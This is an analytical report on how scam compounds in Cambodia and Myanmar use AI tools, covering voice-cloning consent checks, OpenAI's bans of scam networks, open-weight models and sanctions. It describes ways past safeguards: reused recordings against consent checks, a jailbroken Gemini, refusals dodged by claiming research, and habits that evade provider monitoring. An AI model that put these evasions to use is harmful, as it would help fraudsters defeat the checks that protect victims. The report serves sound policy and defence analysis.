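*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, July 2026) reports the largest experiment, in which 4,100 American adults heard a recording or read a transcript of a scam call, with AI voices in some conditions and human voices in others. Overall, 16.5 percent answered that they would or might comply. The rate reached 36 percent for a call from a sister in distress, whose voice the researchers had cloned. Participants had to imagine that she was their sister, so a clone of a real sister's voice might persuade more people. But saying they would comply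 is easier than sending money, and those who answered "might" include people who would have hung up.

Heiding and colleagues concluded that the main danger is cheap automation, because the best AI voices only roughly matched human callers. They estimated that phone scams lose money if the callers earn American wages, while the more successful AI voices would make $1 to $3 an hour. Scam compounds don't pay American wages, so their managers would compare the software with captive workers. A few dollars an hour is attractive only to an operator who can run many calls at once, and that operator would not need a compound.

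### Proof of consent

A hosted voice service can require proof that a speaker has consented to cloning, while the developer of a downloadable model has no way to require it from users. But Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) examined six companies with hosted services and found that four took no basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

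According to NBC Miami, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only had users tick a box to confirm that they had permission to clone the voice. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got past this with an existing one. Descript did best by requiring a specific spoken statement of consent, which is hard to fake without a clone from another service, so its protection depends on the other services' checks.

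Students at UCLA's law school tested Speechify again for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated 27 July. Speechify now showed a script for the speaker to read, but did not check that the recording matched it. The tick-box remained, and anyone with an email address could open an account. The students used cloned and ready-made voices to read out the text of known scams, including a plea from a grandchild who needed bail. The complaint argues a case against one company, and the other five companies may have improved since 2025. Still, Speechify had 16 months to fix a weakness that Consumer Reports had publicised.

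A strict consent check would protect people whose voices criminals want to clone. It would do much less against romance-baiting, where any pleasant voice works and a service's stock voices are available without any proof. Consent was not an obstacle for the Taipei ring either, since it employed both the engineer and the women.

### VibeVoice and its copies

On 26 August 2025, Microsoft published the weights of the large version of VibeVoice, which can generate long conversations with up to four speakers from text and samples of their voices. Nine days later it tried to withdraw the tool by deleting the model from Hugging Face and the code from GitHub, according to PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), the page for a user's backup. Microsoft said it had found the tool being used "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" but did not describe the misuse, and no public evidence connects VibeVoice to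 organised crime.

The user had already saved the code and models. VibeVoice's licence allows anyone to copy and redistribute it, so Microsoft had little legal basis to object. The Hugging Face collection *vibevoice-models*, online in May 2026, contains a copy uploaded just before the withdrawal. The model was still available on Hugging Face as *VibeVoice-7B-hf* in August 2026, nearly a year after Microsoft deleted it.

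The collection's maintainer lists three safeguards from Microsoft (a spoken disclaimer, an inaudible watermark and a log of requests) and claims that the copies preserve all three. This is very unlikely to be true of the log, because a model running on someone else's computer does not have to send Microsoft anything. The watermark could help investigators identify a recording if the person who made it left the watermark in place.

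Microsoft was more careful with the next version, a real-time VibeVoice model released in December 2025. It limited the model to a fixed set of voices "to mitigate deepfake risks" and asked anyone who wanted another voice to contact its team, according to GitHub's *VibeVoice* (2025). In March 2026 Mistral released Voxtral without the encoder that turns a recording into a usable voice, so people who download it can use only the built-in voices, according to vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*. Withholding the encoder is a stronger safeguard than withdrawing a model after release, since nobody can copy a file that the developer never published. But Qwen3-TTS came out between those two releases with cloning included, under a licence that permits almost any use.

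## OpenAI's bans of scam accounts in Cambodia and Myanmar, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI can close the account of a ChatGPT user it suspects of scamming, whereas Microsoft could not recall VibeVoice. Between February 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI described nine scam networks that it traced, with varying confidence, to Cambodia or Myanmar. It chose which cases and extracts to publish and has not released the underlying logs.

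### February 2025: golf and five-star reviews

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) covers two Cambodian networks. The first ran romance-baiting scams. Its operators mostly worked in Chinese and wrote to targets in Japanese and English. They posed as young women, using photographs that were in some cases copied from real influencers, and replied to social media posts, often about golf, by men over 40, often in medical professions. They used ChatGPT mainly to translate chats that were already under way. Sometimes they asked it to reply as a flirty young woman and supplied her education, job and hobbies, which typically included some online investing.

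OpenAI does not disclose how it first noticed these accounts. The logs it reviewed covered most of the fraud in sequence, from the golf comment to the excuses given when a target tried to withdraw money. They also included many failures, some with targets who called the chat a scam. After the ban, OpenAI shared its findings with other companies, and Meta traced the activity to what it called a "newly stood up scam compound in Cambodia".

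It was Meta that tipped off OpenAI about the second network. The accounts translated between Urdu and English for a task scam, in which the victim gets an easy online job and then has to pay to collect the wages. Here the job was writing five-star reviews for imitation luxury brands. Many targets were sceptical, and OpenAI thought few of them paid.

### June 2025: a text to an investigator

Another task scam sent job offers to apparently random British mobile numbers, including an OpenAI investigator's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) named the operation "Wrong Number". The scammers offered more than $5 for a single TikTok like, at least 500 times what some online sellers charge.

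The text message apparently started the investigation. OpenAI then found the same invented employers in many ChatGPT conversations, which helped it connect the accounts. The operators translated between Chinese and six other languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. Some "employees" demanded refunds, so at least a few people had probably paid. ChatGPT had produced the first text message but apparently not the WhatsApp greeting that followed, so a provider may see only part of a conversation. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not report what the network did next.

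### October 2025: staged investors and a dormitory list

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. One Cambodian group used ChatGPT to write biographies for fake investment experts and to reply to targets as those experts. Another sent mass text messages to American numbers, including one that belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The texts invited people to a WhatsApp group where half a dozen investors seemed to be discussing their trades. The scammers had written the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in one block.

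After WhatsApp banned the groups, the operators told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them, evidently hoping to continue with the same people elsewhere. Cambodian scammers also asked ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing.

The Myanmar accounts belonged to a scam centre whose staff also used ChatGPT to draw up schedules, draft announcements, manage finances and assign desks and dormitory places. Some users asked what criminal penalties people faced for online fraud. They could have been managers weighing the risks or captives wondering whether it was safe to go to the police.

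### February 2026: "Klub Romantis"

The most automated Cambodian case is "Date Bait", described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The network advertised a fake dating agency, Klub Romantis, to Indonesian men who liked golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, had the man choose a type of woman and sent him on to Telegram. There, people using ChatGPT and software that called OpenAI's models through the API both handled the conversation. Once they had gained his trust, a human "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay for a series of "missions", each more expensive than the last, ending with a demand the scammers called "the kill".

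Gressel and colleagues' insiders had described both the partial automation, as a pilot, and the handover to a more senior person.

Some users identified themselves as scammers, including one who gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. Staff also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports that listed each victim with an estimate of how much the last payment could bring in. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and the API customer. The ban would have interrupted the automated part of the operation, but the workers could have continued typing messages themselves.

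The number of victims and the sums taken are uncertain. OpenAI writes that the network was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Its main evidence is the scammers' own messages, which suggest only that they were in contact with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI also converts a demand for 20.5 million rupiah into $12,000, when the correct figure is about $1,200.

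The same publication covers "False Witness", another likely Cambodian operation, which targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It invented at least six law firms, imitated the FBI's complaints website and charged advance fees to recover the losses. The operation used ChatGPT to translate messages and produce fake bar association cards.

### July 2026: Poipet

OpenAI traced the last case, which began with a lead from WhatsApp, to a network in or around Poipet, a Cambodian town on the Thai border. The network's staff ran several kinds of scam at once and often mixed them, for example by using a dating persona to sell gold investments. They translated chats and generated images of forged passports, legal notices and a cryptocurrency trading screen. OpenAI estimated from their messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, and individual victims had reportedly lost thousands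 of dollars.

After the ban, OpenAI gave identifying details to other companies and to "relevant authorities", and took steps to make it harder for the group to return. It did not publish how many accounts it banned or how long they had been active.

### What a provider can see and police usually cannot

Police who raid a compound get the testimony of frightened workers and whatever phones and computers the managers have not moved or wiped. OpenAI could read some of the Poipet group's paperwork while the business was running. Police could ask OpenAI for the same records, but only if they knew the accounts existed.

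The Poipet users kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments. Debt bondage is a standard sign of forced labour, and a ledger written by managers is harder to dispute than a survivor's memory of the debt. Staff also translated discussions of expired visas and work permits. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention, escape attempts and the possibility of trafficked workers being prosecuted. OpenAI could not establish any particular person's circumstances from these exchanges, and a court would still need to know who typed them.

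The group created images advertising "chatter" jobs in Poipet with flights, meals, accommodation and visas. According to The Record, it aimed them at people in India. These advertisements may be the most useful evidence, because a social media company or the Indian police could act on them before an applicant travels and is trapped.

OpenAI does not name the authorities it contacted, and it reports no rescue or arrest that followed. A tip to police bribed by the compound's managers could endanger workers who had talked about escaping. A ban also stops the provider from seeing activity in the compound. It may hurt captives in the short run, because workers who can no longer use the model to translate still have quotas to meet.

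### Why the tips came from outside

OpenAI says what first led it to the accounts in only three of the nine cases, and all three leads came from outside its own monitoring: Meta's tip, the text message to the investigator and WhatsApp's tip. AP's inquiry also led it to three more scam accounts. A reader commenting on Schneier's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) asked why OpenAI had not spotted the Poipet group by itself.

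Part of the explanation is probably that the target of a scam never sees the scammer's ChatGPT account. The target can report the sender of a suspicious WhatsApp message, and WhatsApp can then look for accounts that behave the same way, but the target has no way to report the ChatGPT user who drafted the message. The three leads don't prove that OpenAI's monitoring is weak, because companies readily thank their partners in public and have good reason to keep their own detection methods secret.

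Monitoring is also difficult because many of the requests are harmless in most people's hands. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the full October edition, places much of the abuse in this "gray zone", which includes translations. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour, whereas the filters in Gressel and colleagues' tests judged single messages. It is fairly easy to recognise an account that translates affectionate messages all day for several invented women alongside another that calculates staff fines. The approach works best against careless groups, since a compound that kept its payroll out of ChatGPT and gave each worker a separate account would leave fewer connections to find.

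### Ping, zing and sting

Since June 2025 OpenAI has divided every scam into three steps. The "ping" is the first contact, such as a text message, an advertisement or a comment about golf. The "zing" is the attempt to stir a strong emotion, such as affection, greed or panic. The "sting" is the demand for money or valuable information. In romance-baiting the zing takes weeks, while a fake police officer may combine it with the ping in one message.

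The scheme is useful for comparing cases and simple enough for potential victims to remember. It also fits frauds much older than computers, including the nineteenth-century swindles by letter and telegram that OpenAI mentions. Because a scam has a ping, a zing and a sting whether people or chatbots write the messages, the scheme cannot show whether AI has changed the business.

### Efficiency gains or new capabilities?

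OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that all the scam operations it had banned that year had used AI mainly "as a scaling and efficiency tool", and that most had added it to their existing methods. Its better-known statement in the same publication, that it had found no evidence of "novel offensive capabilities", is about hacking, and is broader and harder to defend than the claim about scams.

The chat logs do support it as a description of what these users asked for. Most requests were for translations, messages and social media posts, and the insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues independently described the same routine.

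OpenAI doesn't have the evidence to support this as a claim about what AI does for organised fraud. The company sees only the scammers it catches among its own customers, and they are probably less careful than the ones it misses. It cannot see the face swaps that Haotian's customers run on their own computers, or the requests that a group sends to other companies' models. OpenAI noted in the October edition that the people it banned were increasingly using several models. It also cannot see how much a group earned before it had ChatGPT, so it has no baseline.

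The distinction between efficiency gains and new capabilities is also less clear than it sounds. A Chinese-speaking manager could always have hired interpreters, so machine translation is an efficiency gain for him. But few compounds would have hired a Kinyarwanda interpreter, and cheap machine translation can make a country worth targeting for the first time.

OpenAI also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to commit them, but it has not published its method. People who ask whether a message is a scam are easy to count because they mention scams, whereas fraudsters mostly ask for translations. Every scammer OpenAI misses raises the ratio, so three to one is probably too high.

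### Anthropic's dating apps and Google's lawsuit

In a case reported by Anthropic, AI did much more than translate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, mentions a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives the details. In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks, over 4,700 invented people controlled by AI talked with at least 25,000 real users. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, roughly 94 per user, or nearly seven a day. About three quarters of the profiles available for matching were AI. Employees stepped in when a user asked for a video call or wanted to move to another platform.

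If one typist can manage 50 conversations, 25,000 users would occupy up to 500 typists. The studio could hardly have run the same business by hand, so the difference is more than efficiency. Still, the case doesn't show that a scam compound could do the same. The apps sold virtual coins that users needed for matches and messages, so the studio earned money from the chatting itself. It never had to talk anybody into a large investment, the step that compounds reserve for senior staff. The studio also has no known link to a scam compound.

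According to Schneier (2026), in *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini*, Google sued Outsider Enterprise, a group which sold phishing kits over Telegram. These kits are tools for luring people to imitation websites that collect their passwords or card numbers. The group offered nearly 300 templates and taught customers to use Gemini, Google's own model, to copy the websites of YouTube, Google and New York's E-ZPass road toll system.

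Google could do more than close Gemini accounts. It worked with AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile to block many of the text messages, and its messaging app filters scams as they arrive. OpenAI and Anthropic are not positioned to block messages between criminals and victims in this way, so they need to pass on what they find. The lawsuit may achieve little if the defendants stay in China, and Schneier, who supports it, was unsure it would have any effect. Phishing pages are also easier to target than romance-baiting because they copy a real company's name and design, which the company can recognise.

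In November 2025, a month after OpenAI's efficiency claim, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains. Its evidence was malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while running, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim about scams.

### Returning users, missed accounts and money saved

OpenAI acknowledges that large scam centres "very often" try to start again after a disruption, but it does not say how often they succeed in returning. Returns are hard to count because a banned user who comes back unrecognised looks like a new customer. OpenAI could still publish how many accounts it later linked to each banned network and how soon they appeared, since a ban sets a group back much more if the group needs a month to return rather than an hour.

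OpenAI seems to be making it harder to open replacement accounts. Around 2 November 2026 it began to limit how many paid accounts could share a device or a payment card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. On 8 November many users complained that their accounts had vanished. Some had resold API credit or shared subscriptions, but others said they had done neither. OpenAI had not explained the bans when the article appeared, and nothing connects them to scam compounds. The limits would inconvenience a compound that runs fifty paid accounts on one company card. They would not affect the free version, which many of Duncan Okindo's fellow captives at KK Park used.

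The share of scam accounts that OpenAI catches is also unknown, but it is probably small. If only a tenth of the 300,000 workers in OHCHR's estimate used ChatGPT, that would be 30,000 people. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported disrupting just over 40 networks in 20 months, including ones for propaganda and hacking. The company very likely bans many more accounts than it writes about, but it publishes no total for scams. Better figures are possible, since Anthropic has classified the techniques used by 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Neither company has offered anything similar for scams in these publications.

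OpenAI also does not estimate the losses its bans prevented. To do so, it would have to know what the scammers did afterwards, and a group that switched to another translator the next morning might lose almost nothing. Warning the victims or their banks might have saved more money. The Date Bait reports recorded each victim's identity and how much the scammers still hoped to take, so a warning could have stopped the next payment, whereas closing the accounts left the scammers with their Telegram contacts. OpenAI does not report whether anyone warned the victims or their banks.

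## Whether bans matter when open-weight models can be downloaded

A network that OpenAI bans can open an account with another company or download an open-weight model, which no company can switch off. This is why some argue that bans are futile. Translation and friendly chat need only a modest model, good open-weight models are free, and reseller software such as CloudSeven already connects to suppliers of both closed and open-weight models.

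The opposing argument is that bans still matter. Open-weight models were available when Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, yet all 34 used ChatGPT. Compounds seem to value convenience, so losing it should hurt them. An account on a provider's servers also leaves evidence, such as the debt ledgers from Poipet. Outsiders would probably never see that evidence if the compound ran the model on its own computer.

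The preference for ChatGPT is weaker evidence than it first appears, because workers had a good, free service and few of them seem to have lost it. It shows what managers prefer when nobody stops them. After several bans, their choice would depend on how good the alternatives are, what they cost and how hard they are to run.

### How good the model has to be

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its combined index of AI abilities was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

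Other measurements show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months as of October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for the same skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen.

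A scam compound needs a model that can keep up a friendship, not the best model available. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the main model in Gressel and colleagues' experiment, did that for a week. It was released in February 2025 and scores 142.0 on Epoch's index. Open-weight models had passed that score before the researchers published their paper in December 2025. The May 2025 version of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 142.2, and Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145.8 in July. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, also open-weight, reached 151.6 in April 2026.

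Epoch's index is a poor guide to whether a model can write flirtatious messages in Indonesian. Open-weight models may also be weaker in languages with little written material online, such as Kinyarwanda, which the "Wrong Number" operators used. A compound that switches to an open-weight model might lose some of its reach among Rwandans, but would probably notice little difference when targeting Americans or Italians.

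The largest open-weight models need several expensive graphics processors, but smaller models catch up fairly quickly. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. By that estimate, a good gaming computer could run a model as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet by early 2026, or by early 2027 if the delay is twice as long. Haotian's customers already own such computers for face-swapping.

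### Documented use by criminals and spies

The published cases from 2025 and 2026 involve hackers, spies, police and sellers of criminal software. None describes a scam compound running its own open-weight language model.

OpenAI's October 2025 edition describes a possible switch to another model, though the users were probably spies rather than a fraud gang. The Chinese-speaking users had ChatGPT write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, then asked it to research how DeepSeek could automate more of the work. They seemed to want software that would read web pages, compile a list of targets and write something to interest each one. Their activity overlapped with espionage campaigns that security companies had already reported, and their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks. OpenAI could not confirm that they built the system or, if they did,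 which model it used.

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented a hacker based in Zhuhai, China, who had DeepSeek look for vulnerable servers and try to break into them. The hacker also tried OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 infers that such controls probably led the hacker to choose the most permissive model.

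This case is the best public evidence that safeguards on closed models push criminals towards open-weight ones. It also shows that switching can leave them worse off, or at least doesn't guarantee success. None of the attacks that DeepSeek's model ran by itself succeeded, whereas the hacker's manual attacks stole data from three organisations. The hacker also used the model through DeepSeek's own API, so the company could have monitored the account and closed it, as OpenAI did.

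OpenAI's February 2026 edition describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The reports described an effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and mostly Chinese models running on its own machines, where no provider could monitor them. The people involved were apparently officials with a state's resources, but many scam compounds also have hundreds of staff and a software team, so they should be able to run a model themselves.

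Criminals without such a team can pay a vendor instead. The cybersecurity company Group-IB reports that several vendors sell "dark LLMs", language models built for scams and malware that run on the vendors' own machines. Briefly's *For the price of Netflix, crooks can rent AI crime ops* summarises its findings. The vendors' advertisements show that these models are for sale, but they are weak evidence of how good the models are or whether any compound has bought one.

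Criminals might also use open-weight models on other people's computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000 computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a free program for open-weight models, where anyone on the internet could reach them. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so the owners or their software must have changed the setting. According to Vicens, in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, the researchers found hundreds of installations from which somebody had removed the guardrails, and they warned that criminals could take over such machines to produce spam and phishing messages. Most of the owners are probably hobbyists or careless businesses.

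Some criminals have found ways to keep using closed models. Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker’s Fraud Campaign* (2026) describes a fraudster known as "bandcampro" who had worked mostly by hand since 2021. He then manipulated Google's Gemini into ignoring its safeguards and used it to spread malware, promote financial schemes and impersonate an American veteran. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found that his only real cost was stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer. A stolen key gives a criminal free use of a strong closed model and makes him look like a legitimate customer to the provider.

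The lack of a documented compound case is weak evidence that compounds avoid open-weight models. OpenAI can publish what its users did, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see what a compound does with a copy on its own computers. The insiders' testimony is better evidence, though it dates from 2024 and 2025. Their bosses had forbidden Chinese models for fear of surveillance, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. That fear makes sense for a service on Chinese servers, but much less for a downloaded copy that runs offline, so managers may drop the rule if they learn the difference.

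### The price of 5,000 replies

The insiders also said that trafficked labour was cheaper than using an API. To test this, suppose software handles 100 conversations a day and sends 50 replies in each, or 5,000 replies. For each reply, the model reads 3,000 tokens of instructions and recent chat and writes 60. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. The daily total is 15 million tokens read and 0.3 million written.

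The prices below are assumptions. The closed model's price is the 2025 list price of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the next two are round figures near 2025 levels. The worker's cost is much less certain. Some survivors had to pay $3,000 to leave. If that is a worker's value to a manager, it comes to about $5.50 a day over an 18-month contract. Food, a bed, guards and a share of the rent could plausibly bring the total to $20 a day.

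| Method | Assumed price | Cost per day | Replies per day | Cost per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | $3 per million tokens read, $15 per million written | $49.50 | 5,000 | 1.0 cent |
| Open-weight model on a hosting company's servers | $0.30 per million read, $1 per million written | $4.80 | 5,000 | 0.1 cent |
| Open-weight model on a rented graphics processor | $2.50 an hour for 12 hours | $30 | 5,000 | 0.6 cent |
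| Captive worker | $20 a day | $20 | 720 | 2.8 cents |

If a worker sends one message a minute throughout a 12-hour shift, sending 5,000 messages would take seven workers, costing about $140. The rented processor would have to read only about 350 tokens a second, probably a small part of its capacity, so a busy division could spread the $30 over many more conversations.

On these figures, even the closed model costs about a third as much as the workers. This contradicts the insiders, but several different assumptions would bring the estimate closer to their claim. The software in Gressel and colleagues' experiment also used a model for jobs besides writing replies, such as judging whether a participant wanted to talk and summarising earlier chats. If each reply required three calls of the same size, the closed model would cost $148.50 a day, slightly more than the seven workers. The compound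 would also have to pay programmers to build and maintain the system.

Managers may also count only what they would save by using fewer workers. A compound that already has guards, dormitories and captives saves little more than the cost of food when it replaces a captive. At $5 a day each, seven workers cost $35, which is less than the closed model. Managers can also sell workers or hold them for ransom. The insiders' claim was therefore believable for a strong closed model in 2025.

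It is hard for workers to compete on cost with the hosted open-weight model. The model's replies for the day cost $4.80, so each of the seven workers would have to cost less than 70 cents a day to be cheaper. If each reply takes three calls, the limit rises to about $2, which would hardly pay for food. These are 2025 prices, and Gressel and colleagues expected API costs to keep falling. If compounds still rely on captive typists, the price of a model is unlikely to be the main reason. The workers may be better at holding a target's interest, or managers may not trust software with a target they have spent weeks on.

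Some operators have already paid for automation. The network OpenAI calls "Date Bait" used the company's API alongside human workers, and its operators asked ChatGPT how to connect the API to their own software. They presumably expected automation to be worth the fees, though OpenAI does not report what they spent.

Most compounds now copy and paste into free AI accounts. A manager who loses those accounts and pays a hosting company instead might spend $5 a day on a workload that needs seven typists. At the revenue per worker that USIP assumes in its estimate, seven workers bring in $2,450 a day. A ban therefore cannot make the fraud unprofitable by raising the cost of text. It can only delay and inconvenience the group and reveal information about it.

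### Refusals, monitoring and identity checks

Switching models affects each safeguard differently. Refusals matter least in romance-baiting because most requests look harmless. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026) cites studies in which people got past refusals by claiming to be doing research or writing a novel. Users can also remove refusals from an open-weight model, though a romance scammer would seldom need to.

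Account monitoring is more useful, because it can connect the affectionate translations to the staff fines. If a group moves to another closed provider, the new company can monitor it too, but starts without the earlier logs. It can recognise the group sooner if the first company passes on email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers. A company that hosts open-weight models also receives its customers' text and could look for the same patterns. Monitoring ends completely only when the group runs the model on its own machines.

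OpenAI's existing records from Poipet would remain useful to investigators even if the group switched to a downloaded model and never opened another account. A privately run model can also leave evidence. Unit 42 learned about the Zhuhai hacker because the AI agent accidentally made its working directory public, including API keys and records of its attacks. Police who seize a compound's server might find chat history on it if the managers have not wiped it.

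Identity checks can stop a customer before the first message, but only if other suppliers also require them. Otherwise a banned group will go to a company that asks only for an email address. Checks also work poorly against front companies such as HiSeven, and they don't stop someone using a stolen API key, because the provider has checked the key's rightful owner. Nor do they apply to someone who runs a model copied from a friend's hard drive, since no provider is involved.

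Protections on the target's side work whichever model the scammer uses. Gressel and colleagues suggest that people could ask an online acquaintance to solve a counting or spatial puzzle that humans do better than language models. This would not expose a human scammer who gets help from a chatbot, and it may not work against language models for long. Epoch AI found that models' scores on a spatial reasoning test based on photographs of furniture assembly rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. Warnings from banks and messaging apps should stay useful longer because they can respond to the request for money, which the scam needs.

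### What face-swapping shows about free models

Criminals who swap faces have already switched to downloadable models. Haotian's face-swapping software relies at least partly on the free model inswapper, but customers still paid for the software, largely to get installation and support. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites a Chinese-language advertisement that offered face-swapping software with round-the-clock support and "door-to-door delivery" throughout Cambodia.

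The seller claimed to have installed the software at more than 1,000 compounds. This is probably an exaggeration, since Gressel and colleagues identified only a little over 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. The claim could still be true, because they thought many more sites were undiscovered and the seller may have counted every office separately. Either way, the advertisement suggests that buyers want a working service more than they want a model.

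If compounds moved to open-weight language models, many would probably buy them the same way. A vendor would set up the model, keep it running and add translation and customer records. Police could pursue that vendor, as they could pursue Haotian. But text would give police fewer leads than video does, because each face-swap performer needs a powerful computer, while a single server can answer text messages for a whole floor, and it doesn't matter if a reply arrives ten seconds late. Compounds with their own programmers could probably run a model without a vendor.

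OpenAI and Google can still close the accounts of criminals who use their models for translation, which lets them disrupt operations and collect evidence in a way InsightFace cannot. This advantage will last only as long as operators find closed services more convenient than open-weight models. Frequent bans make closed services less convenient, so enforcement may gradually push the best-organised groups to open-weight models, where the companies can't observe them. This is a reason to learn as much as possible from each investigation before closing the accounts.

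### Proposals for open releases and hosting companies

Developers could assess a model's risks before publishing its weights, or decide not to publish them. According to a news report on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Microsoft evaluates models before release, including for use on users' own exposed servers. Meta declined to answer questions about developers' responsibility for later abuse and pointed to its protective tools for Llama developers and its guide to responsible use. Those tools help a business that wants a safe product, but a scam operator can leave them out.

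Restricting releases would do little against romance-baiting because the scams rely on ordinary abilities such as translation and friendly conversation. Mistral was able to release Voxtral without its voice-cloning component and still give users a working speech model, but a chatbot that couldn't translate or hold a friendly conversation would not be worth releasing. Any limit would also have to cover models as capable as those of early 2025, which people have already downloaded and copied. Microsoft's attempt to withdraw VibeVoice shows how hard it is to recall a model after that.

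Rules in the United States or Europe would also miss many of the leading suppliers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, whose open-weight models are among the strongest on Epoch AI's index. Restrictions would also greatly harm legitimate users. Semafor notes that open-weight models let people adapt a model to their needs and collaborate more easily. The case for restricting releases is stronger for hacking or biological weapons, where a delay of several months could give defenders time to prepare, than for scams, where it is already too late for such a delay.

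Duties on hosting companies look more practical. A company that runs open-weight models for paying customers could check customers' identities and watch for patterns of abuse, much as OpenAI does. C4ADS's proposal of identity checks before API access could apply to these companies, although it does not single them out. The main objections are cost and privacy. Small hosts would struggle to pay for an investigations team, and some businesses choose a host because they don't want anyone reading their data. A criminal group could also move to a host in a country without such duties, or use a stolen API key.

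Identity checks seem a reasonable compromise for large hosts, which already collect payment details, because the checks reveal nothing about what a customer writes. Hosts could then focus their monitoring on accounts that another company or the police have flagged. This would probably stop the careless groups and push the rest towards slower or less reliable services.

A company that rents out graphics processors is less able to detect misuse than one that runs the model. It knows who pays and how heavily the machine is working, but it normally does not see the messages, and a scam operation's chatbot may look like any company's customer service. A model on a home computer has no commercial host at all. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* found many of the exposed installations on residential connections and concluded that governance must distinguish managed cloud services from scattered private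 machines.

C4ADS also proposes that investigators document the APIs and cloud platforms inside any software they examine, and that authorities agree on criteria for deciding whether a vendor knowingly supports scams. These proposals depend less on which model a group uses. A reseller can easily change models, but its customers, sales staff and payment records are harder to replace, and a prosecutor would need them to show that the seller knew who was buying.

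## The Prince Group and Huione: sanctions, seizures and arrests

Anyone selling AI tools to criminals needs customers with money and a way to collect it, whichever model the tools use. Since October 2025, American and British authorities have tried to cut off both the customers and the payment channels. They accuse the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, of running scam compounds behind a bank and a property business. The US Treasury has also shut Huione out of the dollar system. Huione is a Cambodian financial group whose payment service and guarantee marketplace served many compounds and their suppliers.

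### Who has to obey a designation

The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, publishes a list of the people and firms it has designated for sanctions. Americans who hold property belonging to anyone on the list must freeze it, report it to OFAC and stop dealing with the owner. The same applies to any company in which designated people together own at least half, even if the company is not on the list. OFAC can fine a business that breaks the rules unknowingly, so American companies have good reason to check their customers.

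Most banks in Bangkok or Phnom Penh also check the list, because they need dollars and few would give up access to them for one rich customer. A foreign bank usually sends dollars through a correspondent account, which it holds at a bank in the United States. If a designated Cambodian company pays a Thai supplier in dollars, the American bank handling the payment has to block it. The US Department of the Treasury's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks* explains that a Cambodian bank would break American law if it disguised the customer's name to get the payment through. Foreigners who deal with designated people also risk being designated.

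Cryptocurrency weakens this pressure because a scam operator with bitcoin in his own wallet can pay a supplier without a bank. When OFAC designated Chen Zhi, the Prince Group's chairman, it also listed four bitcoin addresses. They held about 15,957 bitcoin, worth $1.78 billion at the time, according to Scorechain's *OFAC Sanctions $1.78B in Bitcoin Linked to Chen Zhi* (2025). Exchanges know from the listing not to handle those coins, but whoever holds the keys can still send them to a new address, which is free to create.

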